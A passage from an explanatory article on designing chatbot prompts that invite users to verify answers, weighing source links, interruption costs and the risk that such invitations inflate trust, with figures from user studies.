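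A reminder to check that appears with every answer is easy to ignore. Users probably feel less awkward questioning a chatbot than a doctor, so designers have more to gain from catching users' attention than from making doubt seem normal. This favours putting unobtrusive source links on every answer and interrupting users only when a claim is doubtful or important.

### Will people put up with it?

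Users may dislike anything that slows them down, and a company may lose them to a competitor as a result. Ren's students could not avoid the three questions by switching to another chatbot. At 18 extra seconds each time, someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day would spend six more minutes a day reflecting, mostly on unimportant matters.

Source links seem easier to accept. When Theta gave a correct answer with an explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how well they could act on it from 5.14 to 6.13 out of 7. People also spent about 13 seconds longer on the question, though this extra time was optional.

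The rule for when to check can also help decide when to interrupt the user. If answering three questions takes 10 cents' worth of the user's time and prevents 2 mistakes in 100, the interruption is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than $5. That would exclude most trivia and include many questions about medicine, law or large purchases. Jaidka and Cai mention a patient who spent weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after following a chatbot's dietary suggestion. An 18-second pause would have been well worth it to avoid that.

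### Can an invitation to check win too much trust?

Inviting people to check an answer may make them feel they do not need to. A person who says "Look it up if you like" sounds honest, partly because a liar would be taking a risk by saying it. A chatbot can say the same thing without that risk, and its developer can train it to do so after every answer.

Some of Kim and colleagues' results support this worry. When Theta gave a bare wrong answer, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. It also lowered the share who said they would ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 47.1%. Several participants said the mere presence of sources made Theta more credible.

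But people agreed with fewer wrong answers when they had sources. When Theta was wrong, people who had sources but didn't open them were right 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for people who had no sources, although the two groups are not strictly comparable. So extra confidence did not lead to more mistakes overall in this experiment, but it might have if the sources had been bad.

A different invitation to check could increase trust enough to cancel out the benefit of the extra checks. Suppose 25% of users check a wrong answer, and 30% of those still accept it, compared with 78% of users who don't check. In total, 66% accept the wrong answer. Now suppose an invitation raises the share who check to 35% but also reassures those who don't, so that 85% of them accept the answer. The total is still 66%, but a company that counted only clicks would think the invitation had worked.

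Researchers who test an invitation to check should therefore measure how many people check, how many accept wrong answers and how many reject right ones. They should also test a version that invites people to check a randomly chosen fact. If people trust the chatbot as much with that version as with one that points to the weakest fact, they are responding to the chatbot's apparent honesty and ignoring the information it gives them.
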